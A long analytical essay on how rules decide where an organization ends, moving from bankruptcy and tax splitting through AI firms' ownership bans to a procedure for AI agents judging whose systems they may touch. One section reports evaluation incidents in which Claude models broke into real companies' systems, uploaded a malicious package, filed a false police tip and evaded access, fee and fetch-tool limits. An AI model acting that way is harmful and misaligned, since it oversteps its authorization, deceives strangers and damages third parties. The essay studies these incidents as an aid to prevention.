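Under a protective constraint, a company may want to count as several organizations. Suppose an AI arranges a deal that produces $110 to share and needs every affected organization's consent. If Alder and one competitor are the only parties and are otherwise alike, the standard solutions of bargaining theory give each $55. If Alder instead sends ten subsidiaries, each claiming a veto as a separate registered entity, the same solutions give each of the eleven parties $10, so Alder's group collects $100.

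A developer could look for an allowance that companies can't increase in this way. Let f(x) be the allowance for a company of size x, which might be a share of the money, a number of votes or a quota of requests. If splitting and merging must never change the total, then

```
f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)     for all sizes a and b
```

As long as allowances are never negative, only one kind of rule satisfies this:

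1. Call the allowance of a company of size 1 *c*. Split that company into *n* equal parts. Their allowances must add up to *c*, so each part gets *c*/*n*.
2. Merge *m* of those parts. The result has size *m*/*n* and gets *cm*/*n*, so the allowance is *c* times the size for every fraction.
3. A larger company never gets less than a smaller one, because f(a + b) equals f(a) plus something that isn't negative.
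4. Any other size *x* lies between two fractions that can be as close together as we like. By step 3, its allowance lies between *c* times the one and *c* times the other, so it must be *cx*.

The allowance has to be proportional to size. One veto per company fails because a company that splits in two gets two vetoes. If Alder's group and the competitor each have 500 employees and the AI divides the $110 in proportion to the number of employees, Alder gets $55 whether it sends one company or ten.

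Economists know this result from bankruptcy, where creditors divide what a failed company has left. Suppose two creditors are each owed $100 and only $100 remains. If the court pays everyone the same amount, up to what they are owed, each gets $50. But if one creditor first splits its claim among four companies owed $25 each, the court makes five equal payments of $20, and that creditor gets $80. A court that instead divides the losses equally rewards creditors who merge their claims. In *Coalitional Manipulations in a Bankruptcy Problem* (1999), de Frutos showed that proportional division is the way to prevent creditors from gaining by splitting or merging. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2007), in *Non-manipulable division rules in claim problems and generalizations*, studied parties who keep their number fixed but shift claims among themselves, as Alder could by moving staff from Birch to Elm.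 They also allowed each party to have several characteristics. Roughly, the rules that prevent parties from gaining by such shifts set aside a separate pot for each characteristic and divide it in proportion to that characteristic, for instance 70% of the votes by staff and 30% by computers.

The measure of size also has to give the same total after a company splits as before. Revenue doesn't, because sales between the parts begin to count as revenue. Assets don't either, because a parent's shares in a subsidiary count on top of what the subsidiary owns. The number of employees comes closer, though a company can put one person on two payrolls.

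Creating a company costs money, so a rule can depart slightly from proportionality without rewarding restructuring. If any split or merger costs at least *k*, nobody gains by exploiting a difference of up to *k* between f(a + b) and f(a) + f(b). A theorem Donald Hyers proved in 1941 implies that such a rule always stays within *k* of a proportional one. When registration costs £100, a rule can therefore safely give each new company a free trial worth $5, but not a veto over a large deal.

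Proportional allowances would give a tenants' association with 12 members almost no weight against a landlord with 1,000 employees, even though the constraint may exist to protect the association. A veto can't be proportional because it can't be divided. A developer who wants every organization to have an equal say therefore needs a test that recognizes Alder's ten subsidiaries as one party. The proof doesn't rule out such a test, because it applies only where a split creates new claimants.

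The formal test invites little gaming of an order to keep out of other companies' systems. If Alder divides its servers among ten companies, the order covers the same servers as before, so Alder gains no extra protection. The test invites much more gaming wherever each organization gets a vote, a quota or a veto.

### Splitting to stay under a tax threshold

Tax thresholds show how many companies act on these incentives. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, firms with annual sales of up to ¥500 million could use a simplified method. Most could assume that their purchases equaled 80% of their sales, regardless of what they had actually bought, and pay the 3% tax on the remaining 20%.

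Under the ordinary method, a hypothetical firm with sales of ¥900 million and purchases equal to 60% of sales would owe 3% of ¥360 million, or ¥10.8 million. If it split into two companies with sales of ¥450 million each, together they would owe 3% of ¥180 million, or ¥5.4 million. The split would save ¥5.4 million a year, which would cover substantial extra administrative costs.

*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2009) compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after Japan's value-added tax began. More of them clustered just below the threshold afterward, which fits the prediction that large firms would incorporate parts of their business separately. The clustering is good evidence that firms responded to the threshold, but weaker evidence that they split up, because some may have turned away sales or underreported them.

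Britain backs up its VAT threshold with something close to a functional test. The tax authority can order that artificially separated businesses be treated as one, after considering their financial, economic and organizational links. The order isn't retroactive, so a business that splits can keep the tax it saved before the order.

### Enron and the 3% rule

Accounting offers a longer history, in which regulators changed the test twice and researchers studied how companies responded. A company that owes money through another entity looks healthier if it can leave that entity out of its accounts. In the 1990s, American companies could leave out a special purpose entity (a company set up for one narrow task) if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets.

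Enron, the Texas energy company that collapsed in 2001, used many such entities. The Powers Report (2002), by a special investigative committee of Enron's board, describes one called Chewco, which bought an outside investor's stake in an Enron partnership for $383 million in 1997. Three percent of that is about $11.5 million. Barclays Bank supplied $11.4 million through loans drafted to resemble equity, but required $6.6 million in cash as security. That left at most $4.8 million at risk, little more than 1% of the purchase price. Chewco's independence was also doubtful, because an Enron employee ran it. When Enron finally added Chewco and the partnership to its accounts, its reported debt for 1997 rose by $711 million.

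Chewco broke the 3% rule, so the case is partly about concealment and poor auditing. But the rule also made the attempt attractive, because with $11.5 million of outside money Enron could have legally kept more than 60 times as much debt off its balance sheet.

American standard-setters replaced the rule in 2003. Under the new one, FIN 46, whoever bore most of an entity's expected losses, or received most of its expected gains, had to include it in their accounts. Because the threshold was still numerical, a bank that sponsored a commercial paper conduit (an entity that borrows for short periods to hold loans) could avoid including it by selling an outsider a note that absorbed just over half of the expected losses. If a $1 billion conduit expects to lose $2 million, a note covering a little more than $1 million of the losses is enough. *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting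 Outcomes* (Bens and Monahan, 2008) found that American banks cut back their sponsorship of conduits after the change, and that some paid for costly restructuring to avoid including the conduits they kept.

Since 2010, a company has generally had to include an entity in its accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and the entity's losses or gains could be significant for the company. Selling a small note no longer helps if the bank still runs the conduit. Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018) found that banks responded to this and a related change by altering their mortgage business itself. Banks that had to bring more entities into their accounts approved a smaller share of mortgage applications and sold more of the mortgages they made. But the 2008 financial crisis had already destroyed much of the market for conduits, so nobody can say how hard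 banks would otherwise have worked to get around the control test.

### Chinese customers of American AI companies

AI companies have begun to repeat this history with their own customers. Anthropic's terms already barred use of its models in certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said that companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It therefore extended the ban to companies whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. According to The Decoder, no major American AI company had done this before.

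Anthropic gave several reasons for barring Chinese-owned entities. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever it operates and whatever its staff would prefer. Subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. They could also train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and then compete with American firms. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

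OpenAI and Google instead decide whom to supply mainly by location. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales are legal because the list doesn't forbid them. Alibaba is asking an American court to take it off the list.

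OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that prohibit distillation. It added that geographical limits alone can't stop sophisticated users, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

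OpenAI's position has some merit, because a customer that may buy openly has less reason to hide its name, and a supplier that knows the name can act on what the customer does. OpenAI said it had suspended API access (the connection that lets other software use its models) for Alibaba-affiliated users in June, over suspected distillation, and had told the American government. So it used location to decide whom to admit, but still removed users because of their affiliation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks acting at that point is too late. Il Sole 24 Ore reports his view that companies based in China shouldn't get the most advanced models from any country.

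Anthropic's stricter test did not end access either. According to another Financial Times report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, the payments company Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance didn't provide access but reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they reached through VPNs that disguised their location. The report relies on unnamed sources, including five ByteDance employees, so its claims are less certain than the sales that OpenAI and Google confirmed.

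If the account is right, the ownership test changed how companies got around the restriction. A company can satisfy a test based on location by having a Singapore subsidiary, and it doesn't need to hide the subsidiary. Anthropic's rule still bans the subsidiary, so Ant had to rely on Anthropic not noticing. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) explains that the practices broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. A customer that Anthropic catches therefore loses its account, but it can open another.

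ByteDance's engineers are a harder case because each subscription belonged to an individual. No shareholding connects the engineers to ByteDance, and a company register wouldn't list the connection. A functional test would count them because they do ByteDance's work at its expense, but ByteDance holds the expense claims that prove this.

Anthropic has therefore turned to signs that don't depend on ownership. It checks the time zones of users' computers and looks for "transfer stations", services that relay requests through accounts abroad. In June it told Congress that it believed Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba had not commented on the accusation. If Anthropic is right, one company appeared as about 25,000 customers, an extreme case of the splitting problem. A limit on each account would have done little to restrain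 it, because the accounts averaged only some 1,150 exchanges each.

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they don't show who owns a company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that users may have to supply a government ID and a selfie. After a policy update on November 12, 2026, some users said they lost their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while others kept theirs. A passport doesn't show where its holder lives now or who employs her, so an AI company that relied on it would turn away Chinese citizens whom its own rules permit.

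### Renting computers abroad

A company can also avoid a restriction on buying something by renting it. American rules limit exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Tom's Hardware article *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two companies leased computing power from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. An ownership test would not have linked the companies to the operators, because leasing requires only a contract.

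For years, export law left a gap for remote access to computing power. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the gap to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network isn't an export. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions.

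The rule requires a chip supplier to get a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain customers. That threshold is roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou, so the headquarters test covers it, while a test based on registration would miss it.

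Adding a subsidiary achieves nothing under this rule, since the new company has the same ultimate parent. Dividing the work among data centers could do more to keep it under the fixed threshold, but the drafters expected that. As Morrison Foerster explain, the count covers "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The rule therefore groups customers by headquarters and data centers by a functional test.

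Whether a customer can still benefit from splitting its work depends on what it wants to compute. Training one large model requires chips that exchange data constantly, so training across unconnected sites would be slow or impossible. Answering millions of separate user questions requires much less data exchange between machines, so a customer could probably spread that work over several operators at little cost.

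The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting requirements. The rule therefore gives a data center company in Malaysia a reason to seek an American parent, and to leave its Chinese parent if it has one.

A company could also move its headquarters. This costs little more than forming a subsidiary if an office with a nameplate counts, but far more if the executives have to move too. Manus, an AI company founded in China, became a Singapore company before agreeing to sell itself to Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that in April Beijing ordered the parties to unwind the sale, claiming jurisdiction on the basis of Manus's continuing presence in China. China was enforcing its own rules, so the case doesn't settle how an American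 official would classify such a company. But it suggests that a Chinese company can't count on escaping one government's test by moving its legal home, because the other government may apply a test based on where the engineers and the technology came from.

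## What can an AI agent check when it acts?

Officials who want to know where a company like Manus belongs can demand its contracts and take months to read them. Birch's agent has to decide about Elm's server in seconds, from a domain name, a network address, a login page and its own instructions. Even if models can apply a legal test to a complete file, the agent doesn't have one. It has clues like these:

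| Clue | What the agent can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Somebody registered this name | Anyone can register a similar name, and one company may use dozens of unrelated ones |
| Security certificate | The server controls the domain, and some certificates also name a company | Most certificates name no company |
| Network address | Whose network the server is on | A rented server appears under the cloud provider's name |
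| Cloud account | Which customer rents the machine | Alder may rent machines for the whole group through one account |
| Working password | The system accepts it | Somebody may have saved it by mistake |
| Instructions | What the person giving the order wants | "Our systems" may be vague, wrong or a lie |

The password is probably the most dangerous clue, because an agent can easily mistake access for permission. If a contractor once maintained both companies' servers, Elm's password could be in Birch's files even though nobody at Elm ever agreed to let Birch in.

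### How browsers group websites

Web browsers have long had to draw boundaries from clues like these. Websites store small files called cookies on a visitor's computer, and an advertising company whose code runs on many websites can use its cookies to follow one person across them. To prevent this, a browser has to decide which web addresses may share information about a visitor.

*A First Look at Related Website Sets* (McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) explains that browsers use the "site" as the default boundary. A site is a public ending, such as .com or .co.uk, plus the name directly before it. So eff.org and act.eff.org are one site, while facebook.com and mayoclinic.com are two. This is a formal test, since the browser only compares text with a list of public endings. It treats two domains as separate sites even when one company runs them, as India's Times Internet does with timesinternet.in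 and indiatimes.com.

Google proposed an exception called First-Party Sets, which would let a company declare that several sites belonged together. Early versions required the sites to have a common owner. In April 2021 the Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for the web's main standards body, called the scheme "harmful to the web in its current form". The reviewers worried that it would weaken the boundary that web security depends on, that browsers would disagree about which sites formed a set, and that it would mainly benefit large companies that run both a browser and other services. AI agents would disagree in the same way if every developer kept its own list of who belongs with whom. Elm would be open to one developer's agents and closed to another's.

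Google redesigned the scheme in 2022 and renamed it Related Website Sets in 2023. A set had a primary site and could add three kinds of member:

- Country versions of a member's domain, such as elm.de for elm.com, which had to have the same owner.
- Service sites, which supported the others and also had to have the same owner.
- Associated sites, which could have a different owner if they clearly showed users that they were affiliated with the primary site.

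The third kind, associated sites, replaced an ownership test with one based on what users can see. That is defensible for a privacy rule, because a visitor who knows that two sites work together may expect them to share data, whoever owns them. But it also let companies with no common owner combine what they knew about a visitor. Google therefore limited the number of associated sites in a set, at first to three. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) describes the later limit of five. An advertising company with 60 partner sites could still have divided them into ten sets of six, but it would have gained little, because the browser wouldn't have linked a visitor's activity across sets.

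McQuistin and colleagues tested whether people could actually see the affiliations. In May 2024 they asked 30 participants to open pairs of websites and judge whether a common organization linked them. The participants gave 430 answers:

| Pair | Judged related | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| In the same set | 72 | 42 |
| Not in the same set | 20 | 296 |

Participants missed 36.8% of the related pairs, although each set was supposed to make its affiliation clear. They probably did better than the public would, because the researchers recruited through social media and their own institutions.

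The same figures show how far an agent could trust appearances. Participants judged 63% of related pairs to be related but only 6% of unrelated ones, so a judgment of "related" multiplies the odds of a real link by about ten. Suppose one in a hundred servers that Birch's agent finds belongs with Birch. If a server looks related, the chance that it belongs rises from 1% to about 9%, so the agent would usually be wrong to go in. The clue would be weaker still if someone imitated Birch's website.

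Software that compared the sites' names or page code would have had difficulty too. The typical associated site's name was seven single-character edits away from the primary site's name. Some pairs shared a word, such as autobild.de and bild.de, but others, such as nourishingpursuits.com and cafemedia.com, had no apparent link in their names. The typical page's code scored 0.04 for similarity to its primary site's code, on a scale from 0 to 1.

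Google's scheme had one check that an agent could copy. Every site in a set had to publish a file listing the set's members at a fixed address, so Birch couldn't claim Elm's website unless whoever controlled that website agreed. An AI agent could look for a similar file on Elm's server before entering, at least until signed credentials for agents are common. The file wouldn't prove that the two companies have the same owner, but the agent needs Elm's consent more than it needs that proof. The check works much less well for restrictive constraints, because a company that wants to escape a ban on Alder won't publish a file that links it to Alder.

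Related Website Sets were never widely used. By March 2024 the list had only 41 sets. Google's staff took a median of five days to approve a successful request. In April 2025 Google gave up its plan to restrict tracking cookies in Chrome, which removed most of the need for exceptions. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire the scheme, citing low adoption of this and related technologies.

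### Who runs a network?

Every server also has a network address. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, and an agent can look up which of them an address belongs to. Finding out which organization runs that network is harder because one organization may run several networks under different names. *AS Relationships*, a 2006 study, grouped networks by the organization named in registration databases, but its researchers had to compile a dictionary of synonymous names by hand.

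The best-known mapping today is AS2Org, from CAIDA, an internet research center in San Diego. According to *Inferring Multiple Relationships between ASes using Graph Convolutional Network* (2021), it uses the records of the internet's address registries, goes back to October 2009 and adds a new version each quarter. Because it relies on registration records, it is a formal test, and it can be wrong for months after a merger. *Back-to-the-Future Whois* (2022) warns that registries' records also contain faulty data when their format changes and nobody adjusts the software that reads them. A lookup based on the network can also name the wrong organization when one organization registers a block of addresses and another's network connects it to the internet. If Elm's addresses reach the internet through Alder's network, the lookup would give Alder's name.

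Later mappings add clues about who runs a network in practice. One, as2org+, draws on PeeringDB, a directory in which network operators describe themselves. *Sibling Prefixes* (2025) switched from CAIDA's mapping to a newer one by Chen and colleagues for data from October 2022 onward. *Red is Sus* (2024), which checked American internet providers' claims about where they offer service, matched providers to networks by email address, email domain, street address and company name. Most matches came from the email domain or the company name. Of the 1,562 groups of networks it found, 1,243 (80%) were identical to groups in as2org+. On average, a group and its counterpart had about 90% of their combined members in common.

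The 80% is encouraging, but these figures measure how often the two methods agree, not how often either is right. Both rely partly on the same registration records, so they can make the same mistake. For example, two small providers that hire the same consultant to run their networks might both list the consultant's email address, and both methods could then wrongly group them as one organization.

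Even a perfect mapping would not be enough for Birch's agent to answer its question. If Birch and Elm both rent servers from Amazon, their addresses all map to Amazon, but so do the addresses of many companies unrelated to Alder. The cloud account is a better clue, if the agent can see it.

### Claude on other people's systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a simulated computer and find hidden text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. One model, an internal research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it realized that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

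In another test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic found that the model had recognized the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the exercise network could reach the company. When the researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

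A better boundary test would have helped Opus 4.7, which relied on two of the worst clues available, but a list of permitted systems would have helped more. None of the instructions said which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thought a clear statement would probably have kept the model off the internet.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding context. Having a task to finish therefore seems to distort a model's judgment about whose system it has reached. A developer could reduce the problem by having a separate copy with no task to finish check the domain, the account and the certificate.

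But knowing the boundary is not enough to keep an agent within it. Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of these incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying results from simulations to real systems.

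The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 were milder, and most of them had little to do with where an organization ends. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. The examples below also draw on Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*:

| What Claude did | Whose system was it? | What went wrong |
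|---|---|---|
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a server | A university's | It bypassed an access control |
| Sent an invented tip through an online form | The Philadelphia police's | It sent false information |
| Queried a database without paying the fee | A state agency's | It worked around a restriction |
| Used link-shortening services to fetch pages | Outside services' | It evaded limits on its own fetch tool |

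The formal, ownership and functional tests would all place the university, the police and the state agency outside Anthropic, so a better test would probably have changed nothing. The police case isn't an intrusion in the usual sense, since anyone may use the tip form. According to the security newsletter *Anthropic's AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but didn't mention forms. Adding forms to the list would close that gap, and so would a general instruction not to tell strangers false things.

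The newsletter also mentions reports that an unreleased model moved from practice government forms to live ones. If the reports are accurate, whose system it was did matter in that case, and checking the domain against a list of practice sites might have prevented the move.

Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. As Rijo points out, it didn't publish the number of incidents or how often they occurred, so outsiders can't work out what share a better boundary test would prevent. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior.

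### Developers' own rules

Developers also publish general rules for how their models should treat outsiders. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should stay within what it has been asked and authorized to do, and should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of those it works for. The constitution defines those it works for as Anthropic, "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. A party's category depends on its role in the conversation, and the constitution gives no test for where an operator's organization ends. If Birch is the operator, Claude still has to work out whether Elm is a third party.

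OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, states that models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. That helps only if the instructions are clear. Birch's manager wrote "our systems" without thinking about Elm, and an agent can't tell from the five values alone whether Elm's server is included.

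Microsoft's draft code of conduct focuses on keeping humans in control, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal reported that month that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that obeyed would have left the state agency's database alone when it couldn't pay the fee. But this requirement would protect Elm less, because Birch's agent has a working password and may never need to work around a rule.

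## Combining the tests

A developer can combine these tests. In the mixed position, it uses a formal or numerical test for ordinary cases and a functional test for companies that try to get around the first one. If counting shares settles most cases, the developer has the resources to investigate the rest, and Alder can't be sure that stopping just below the threshold will work.

### How sanctions and tax law do it

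The simplest combination is an "ownership or control" test. EU and British sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and of companies that those people own or control. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2037* (2025) defines ownership and control for the sanctions over Ukraine. Owning a company means having at least 50% of the proprietary rights or a majority interest. The regulation lists eight signs of control and allows for others. One is the power to appoint or remove most of the board. Another, which is close to a functional test, is managing the business "on a unified basis" while publishing consolidated accounts.

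HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which is enough to show that a listed person owns or controls a company. The first is met if the person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of the board. The second is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could get the company's affairs run as he wishes, "by whatever means", whether or not he has tried. In the Treasury's example, a listed founder transfers his shares to three associates and resigns, but an old deed still lets him replace most of the directors. That power already meets the first condition, which makes the case easier to decide. Without such a document, finding out who is "calling the shots" is a highly factual exercise with "no shortcuts", according to the London barristers' chambers 3VB (2026).

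A rebuttable presumption treats something as true until somebody disproves it. In December 2020 the EU put a Belarusian on its sanctions list, and the next day two banks froze the accounts of EM System, a Lithuanian company in which that person held 50%. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026) accepts that a 50% stake creates a presumption of control over the company and its money, partly because a freeze has to be quick and unexpected, but the company must be able to disprove the presumption and have its money unfrozen. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EM System* notes that the evidence can include the company's governance structure, its articles of association and how it works in practice. The 50% stake is therefore enough to justify the freeze at first, and the company, which has the best access to the functional evidence, has to produce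 that evidence to lift it.

A safe harbour is a set of conditions that guarantees a favourable answer to anyone who meets them. The closest example in sanctions law is the "firewall" in the European Commission's *Guidance Note*, which shuts a listed owner out of a company's decisions and profits while the owner's own assets stay frozen. A company can set one up itself, and the Commission encourages it to have an independent auditor confirm that the owner has no influence. If the national authority is satisfied, it must issue a written confirmation that the company can show to banks and customers. The firewall is weaker than a true safe harbour because an official must still agree that the company meets the conditions.

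Britain's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but abuses it. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) explains that under the "double reasonableness" test, HMRC has to show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", so HMRC loses if reasonable people could disagree. HMRC generally has to refer the arrangement, or an equivalent one, to an advisory panel before it acts, and three of the panel's members give an opinion. Courts must take the opinion into account but needn't follow it.

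A company that gets an advance ruling knows how the rules will apply before it acts. HMRC offers one kind, the advance thin capitalisation agreement, for the tax treatment of loans between related companies. HMRC concluded only two of these agreements in 2024–25, taking 21.7 months on average (EY 2026). An AI developer could probably issue rulings faster.

### A procedure for an AI

These designs fit together into a procedure:

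1. Identify the entity. Find the registered company that holds the server or wants the service, and check its number against the instructions, any named list and any earlier ruling.
2. Trace ownership. Follow the shareholdings with the recursive method and a threshold of "50 percent or more". If Alder's stake reaches the threshold, presume that the company belongs to Alder's group.
3. Look for stated signs of control. The developer publishes these in advance. They might include a right to choose the chief executive, an agreement to vote together, purchases that need Alder's signature, or a sale of shares just after Alder was barred.
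4. Pass unclear cases to a human, with the documents, any innocent explanation and a note of what is missing. Take the cautious option in the meantime.

Two cases show how the combined tests apply to the group. In the first, Alder has authorized an agent to clean up customer records, and the agent comes across each company's systems. In the second, a developer has barred Alder, and each company asks for an account.

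| Company | What the AI finds | May Alder's agent enter? | May the developer serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | It is the named company | Yes, within its instructions | No |
| Birch | Alder owns 60% | Only with Birch's consent | No, unless Birch disproves control |
| Cedar | Birch owns 50% | Only with Cedar's consent | No, unless Cedar disproves control |
| Dogwood | Alder owns 30% and picks the chief executive, and they share systems | Only with Dogwood's consent | Not until a human decides |
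| Elm | Alder owns 100%, but Elm runs itself | Only with Elm's consent | No, unless Elm disproves control |

The first step settles nearly every question about access. Even though Alder owns Elm, the agent should stay out of Elm's systems until somebody with authority at Elm agrees. Systems that Alder and Dogwood share need more care, because Alder can authorize access to its own files there but not to Dogwood's.

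Dogwood is the hard case for the ban. The EU Sanctions Helpdesk's *Why is ownership and control important?* describes a 40% shareholder that controls a company because an agreement lets it appoint most of the board. Choosing one executive is weaker evidence of control, but a reviewer who considered it together with the shared systems would probably refuse Dogwood. Cedar can point out that somebody else owns the other half, though the power to block decisions was part of the reasoning in EM System's case. Elm would need something like a firewall because Alder can replace its directors.

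So Alder's group contains one company for the first purpose and four or five for the second. The difference comes from the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that two companies are one organization for the purpose at hand, J the cost of wrongly joining them and S the cost of wrongly separating them. Joining them has the lower expected cost when

```
(1 − p) J  <  p S,     which is the same as     p  >  J / (J + S)
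```

Suppose that deleting a stranger's records costs $100,000 and pausing to ask for permission costs $100. The AI should treat the companies as one only if it is more than 99.9% sure. Under the ban, suppose refusing an innocent company costs $10,000 and serving Alder by mistake costs $100,000, so the threshold falls to about 9%. If the AI puts the probability for Dogwood at 60%, it should stay out of Dogwood's systems and, if it has nobody to ask, refuse to serve Dogwood.

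Caution doesn't always widen a ban, however. If the service is help with a spreadsheet and serving Alder would do only $100 of harm, the threshold rises to 99% and Dogwood gets the help. Protective constraints call for a narrow definition only of the group whose permission counts. An outsider's agent told to keep out of Alder's systems should avoid all five companies' systems.

### Does the exception swallow the rule?

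If an AI can disregard the share count whenever it suspects avoidance, the count may no longer settle any case. Broad wording in the signs of control adds to this risk. One of the EU's eight signs is a right to use "all or part of the assets" of a company, which, read literally, would mean that a tenant controls its landlord.

Britain's experience suggests that a high standard of proof can keep the exception small. Tax Adviser counted 19 published panel opinions by June 2022, nine years after the rule began, though HMRC may withhold an opinion to protect a taxpayer's identity. HMRC had used the panel's opinions in more than 3,700 notices, because many taxpayers had bought the same schemes. At least 80% of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. An AI developer could similarly have a panel judge a type of restructuring once, and the AI could then apply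 the result to every close copy.

The panel has overwhelmingly sided with HMRC. A minister told Parliament in April 2019 that every opinion so far had favoured HMRC, and HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) reports another finding that a scheme was not a reasonable course of action. This may mean that HMRC refers only flagrant cases or that the panel is too friendly to HMRC, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

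Courts and tribunals are less predictable when they apply other anti-avoidance rules. RPC's *HMRC's appeal dismissed* reports that HMRC lost an appeal over a rule in the tax treaty between Britain and Ireland. Lady Justice Falk reasoned that using an advantage the treaty specifically grants isn't automatically abuse. "Something more is required," as Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* puts it. Ross Martin's *HMRC lose anti avoidance case due to assessments being out of time* describes a 2026 case in which a tribunal agreed that HMRC could treat a subsidiary's reserves as available to its parent, but the taxpayers won because HMRC had acted too late.

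Falk's reasoning applies well to the Alder group. A 49.9% stake in Birch shouldn't count as avoidance by itself, since the developer chose the threshold. The "something more" would be a side letter in which the buyers of the other shares promise to vote with Alder.

### How many cases would reach a human?

OFSI's *Ownership and control*, a summary by the Treasury's sanctions office of 42 responses to its questions, reports that firms applying Britain's control test face higher costs when they must judge on limited information, because they pay for legal advice or reserve decisions for senior staff. An AI that escalated every doubt would bring those costs back.

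How often escalation pays depends heavily on the ownership records. Suppose a human review costs $400 and always gets the right answer, and that serving Alder by mistake still costs $100,000. Reviewing a company that the AI would otherwise serve is then worthwhile if the chance that it belongs to Alder is above 0.4%. Take 50,000 new customers, of whom 50 are secretly Alder's, and the invented search results used earlier for British and American companies:

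| Customers | No owner found | Cost of reviewing them | Fronts caught | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | About 2,500 | $1 million | 25 | $2.5 million |
| American | About 49,500 | $19.8 million | 50 | $5 million |

Reviewing every company without a visible owner makes sense in Britain but not in the United States, where the AI would need some further sign before it called a human. The AI should escalate questions about access even less often. Alder's agent can leave Elm's server alone and finish the rest of its job, and it needs a human only if the job depends on that server.

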